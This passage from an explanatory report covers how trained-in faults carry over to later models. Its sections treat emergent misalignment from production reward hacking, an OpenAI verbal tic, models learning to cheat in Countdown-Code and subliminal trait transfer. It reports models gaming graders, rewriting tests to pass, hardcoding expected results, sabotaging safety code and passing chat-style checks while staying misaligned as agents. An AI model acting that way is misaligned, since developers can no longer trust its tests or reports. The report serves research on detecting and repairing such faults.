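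These experiments used small sets of demonstrations, but *Conditional misalignment* also discusses a case from realistic training. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to exploit its graders in coding environments that Anthropic had used for real training. The model then cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. The researchers next gave it safety training based on human feedback, on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-style tests but was still misaligned when tested as an agent. A developer that ran only chat-style tests would have wrongly concluded that the safety training had fixed the model.

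### How goblins reached GPT-5.5

The goblin habit of OpenAI's models, described earlier as an error found too late, also shows how hard it can be to keep a fault out of the next model. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. OpenAI investigated its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check for those too. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when both OpenAI and its users noticed a larger one.

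OpenAI then found that the habit was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality was prompted to use playful language, which explained some of the difference. OpenAI traced the rest to the personality's reward, which favoured creature words.

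The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but during training creature words also became more common in answers written without that prompt, and by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the first kind of answer to the second.

The models' answers then helped spread the verbal tic further. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain a tic, and the model produces the tic more often. Some of its answers become SFT data, and training on them strengthens the tic. OpenAI found "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data and also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

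OpenAI tried four remedies:

| Remedy | What it changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | The prompts that models received | Mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell |
| Removing the reward | Later reinforcement learning | Too late for the start of GPT-5.5's training |
| Filtering creature words from training data | Later training data | Too late for the start of GPT-5.5's training |
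| Adding an instruction to the prompt in Codex | GPT-5.5's answers in one product | No published measurement |

Retiring the personality removed the context in which the habit was strongest, but it did not change what the models had learned. OpenAI never offered the personality with GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. The instruction in Codex also works around the habit. It tells the model never to mention the listed creatures, or any other animals, unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

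The case doesn't show how much of the habit GPT-5.5 learned from the earlier models' text. Its training began before OpenAI removed the reward, so the reward may have affected it directly too. OpenAI published no comparison in which it removed only the reward or only the affected text.

### Cheating learned from about 190 demonstrations

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied inheritance through demonstrations under controlled conditions. They gave models arithmetic puzzles, each made up of two files. One file contained some numbers, a target and a blank for a formula that reaches the target, and the other contained the test. A model could pass by solving the puzzle or by altering either file. The researchers also checked every formula against the original puzzle, so they knew which answers were cheats.

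OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 solutions for use as demonstrations. As is common, the researchers kept only the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, had passed by cheating. Filtering by test result could not remove them, because they exploited an error in the verifier and so were wrongly marked as good.

The researchers first trained eight models on the puzzles with reinforcement learning alone, and two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other six on the demonstrations and repeated the reinforcement learning. Just after fine-tuning, all six almost never cheated, so a test then would have found nothing wrong. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B came to cheat 80–90% of the time. Gupta and Joshi count only these two of the six as having learned to cheat. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B cheated less than 20% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly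 at all.

The method of cheating also suggests that it came from the demonstrations. When Qwen2.5-7B cheated, it almost always rewrote the test to pass everything, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A model that had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target instead.

Resistance to cheating at 1.2% did not guarantee resistance at higher percentages. When 5%, 10% or 20% of 2,000 demonstrations were cheats, Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time in each case, though it started later at 5%. Cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B originally cheated in 3% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. After both stages of training, it cheated in 38%, usually by writing the expected results directly into its code.

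Removing the cheats before fine-tuning prevented nearly all of this. Cheating stayed close to zero throughout reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy tested. Deletion failed for common chatbot habits, but it may have worked here because the remaining demonstrations gave the model no reason to cheat. The researchers could identify the cheats only because they had an exact check that didn't depend on the faulty test. Developers often have no such check until long after training.

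### Subliminal learning

Deleting bad examples from a model's output may not be enough, because the remaining text can still pass the model's traits to another model trained on it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model that preferred owls generate number sequences, then fine-tuned another model on them. The second model came to prefer owls too. The same method also transferred broad misalignment. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in Nature in 2026.

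One explanation is that the two models started from the same weights. Suppose that liking owls corresponds to a small change Δ in those weights. The student begins without that change and learns to match the teacher's outputs on some prompts *x*, such as requests for numbers. If *J*<sub>*x*</sub> describes how the output on each prompt responds to small changes in the weights, then a first training step with a squared-error loss and step size η moves the student by

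$$\delta = \eta \sum_x J_x^{\top} J_x\,\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta^{\top}\delta = \eta \sum_x \|J_x \Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The second expression can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. Training on any prompt where the change affects the output at all moves the student towards it. The argument holds only when the changes are small and the student and teacher share a starting point, and even then the student may not move far enough to show the trait.

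Transfer becomes much weaker when the models differ. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models, in which a teacher was meant to pass on a preference for an animal to a student through numbers. They counted how often the student ended up with a stronger preference than every comparable student trained on neutral numbers. By chance, this would rarely happen in more than about 4% of runs.

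| Teacher and student | Runs above every neutral student | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Students can therefore acquire a teacher's preference without shared weights, but shared weights make a large difference. Part of the signal was just how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only their frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the original preference, and OLMo students acquired 5–36%.

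Subliminal learning also depends on how the developer trains and prompts the student. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small added set whose capacity depends on its rank. Before training, the model mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time when asked about its favourite animal. After training, the rate was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Most of the increase at rank 32 disappeared when the researchers tested the model without the system prompt used in training, which lowered the rate to 12.9%. They found no transfer of this kind in Llama 3.1.

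Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer with full training, but in a Pythia model about one fortieth the size and with a different training algorithm. Full training therefore doesn't rule out subliminal learning, but nobody has shown how strong the effect is when developers train large models this way. According to Nature Asia's summary of the published study, preferences for animals and trees are also simple traits, and more complex ones might not transfer the same way.

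Preference pairs can carry traits between unrelated models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tests this with a method that scores each existing pair by how much an instruction *s* to show a trait, such as sycophancy, would strengthen a teacher's preference for the answer marked as better:

$$w = \big[\log p(a \mid s) - \log p(b \mid s)\big] - \big[\log p(a) - \log p(b)\big]$$

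Here *p*(*a*) is the probability the teacher gives to answer *a*, and *p*(*a* | *s*) is that probability under the instruction. The researchers chose the pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores and trained five models on them with DPO. The trait became stronger in all five, including four unrelated to the teacher. Because the researchers selected the pairs to produce this effect, the experiment shows that the effect is possible, but not that ordinary labeling errors cause it. SALVE, their method for describing such traits in words, also detected them in the selected data.

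Inspecting text is even less useful when a student learns from text it wrote itself. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores how likely it would have been to write each token. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment passed to students this way, more strongly than through fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. The prompts affected how much misalignment passed to the student, but the teacher determined where it was strongest. The student and teacher had again started from the same model. Distillation from a well-behaved teacher reversed the effect.

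The medical developer's smaller model probably inherited the fault mainly from demonstrations that left out advice to see a doctor, which would teach it that habit without any hidden signal. But if the developer deletes those demonstrations and keeps the faulty policy's other answers, it should still test the smaller model on medical questions, especially if both models started from the same weights.

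### Testing whether a repair has lasted

A test of the repair should include prompts that resemble the wrong examples. The medical developer could start with the prompts from the 3,000 mislabeled pairs and write new questions in the same format, with the same system prompt. It could then change the subject, the format and the system prompt one at a time to see whether the error returns. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more readily to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks within the same subject. Requests for financial or legal advice may therefore reveal more than requests to summarize medical papers.

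Suitable prompts also let a developer find rare failures with far fewer answers. At the 0.41% rate that remained after GPT-4o's repair, a developer needs about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. Without the Python instruction, the rate is a tenth of that, and the developer needs about 7,300 answers.

The developer should repeat the test after every later stage of training, including reinforcement learning, because the cheating in *Countdown-Code* appeared only then. It can find problems earlier by applying a short version of the next planned update to both a copy of the repaired model and a model that never learned from the wrong labels. If only the repaired model stops giving the warfarin warning, the repair was fragile. If both stop, the update caused the problem. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in missing warnings from 10% to 15% requires about 700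 answers from each model.

The developer could also deliberately train copies of both models on the same wrong medical pairs and count how many pairs it takes before the warnings disappear. If the repaired model needs only 40 pairs but the other needs 400, the repair has not removed all the effects of the wrong labels. Rao and colleagues' experience suggests matching the lengths of the good and bad answers first, since a difference in length alone can make a repair look permanent.

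Later models need their own tests, even if the repaired model passes all of these. Before reusing a model's answers, the developer can measure how often they contain the known fault and train a small model on a sample to look for effects that aren't visible in the text. For each release, it should then report results separately by subject and system prompt, because a fault concentrated in 2.5% of responses may barely change the overall average. If the new model gives the warning in all of 3,000 medical answers, the true failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but only for questions like those tested.
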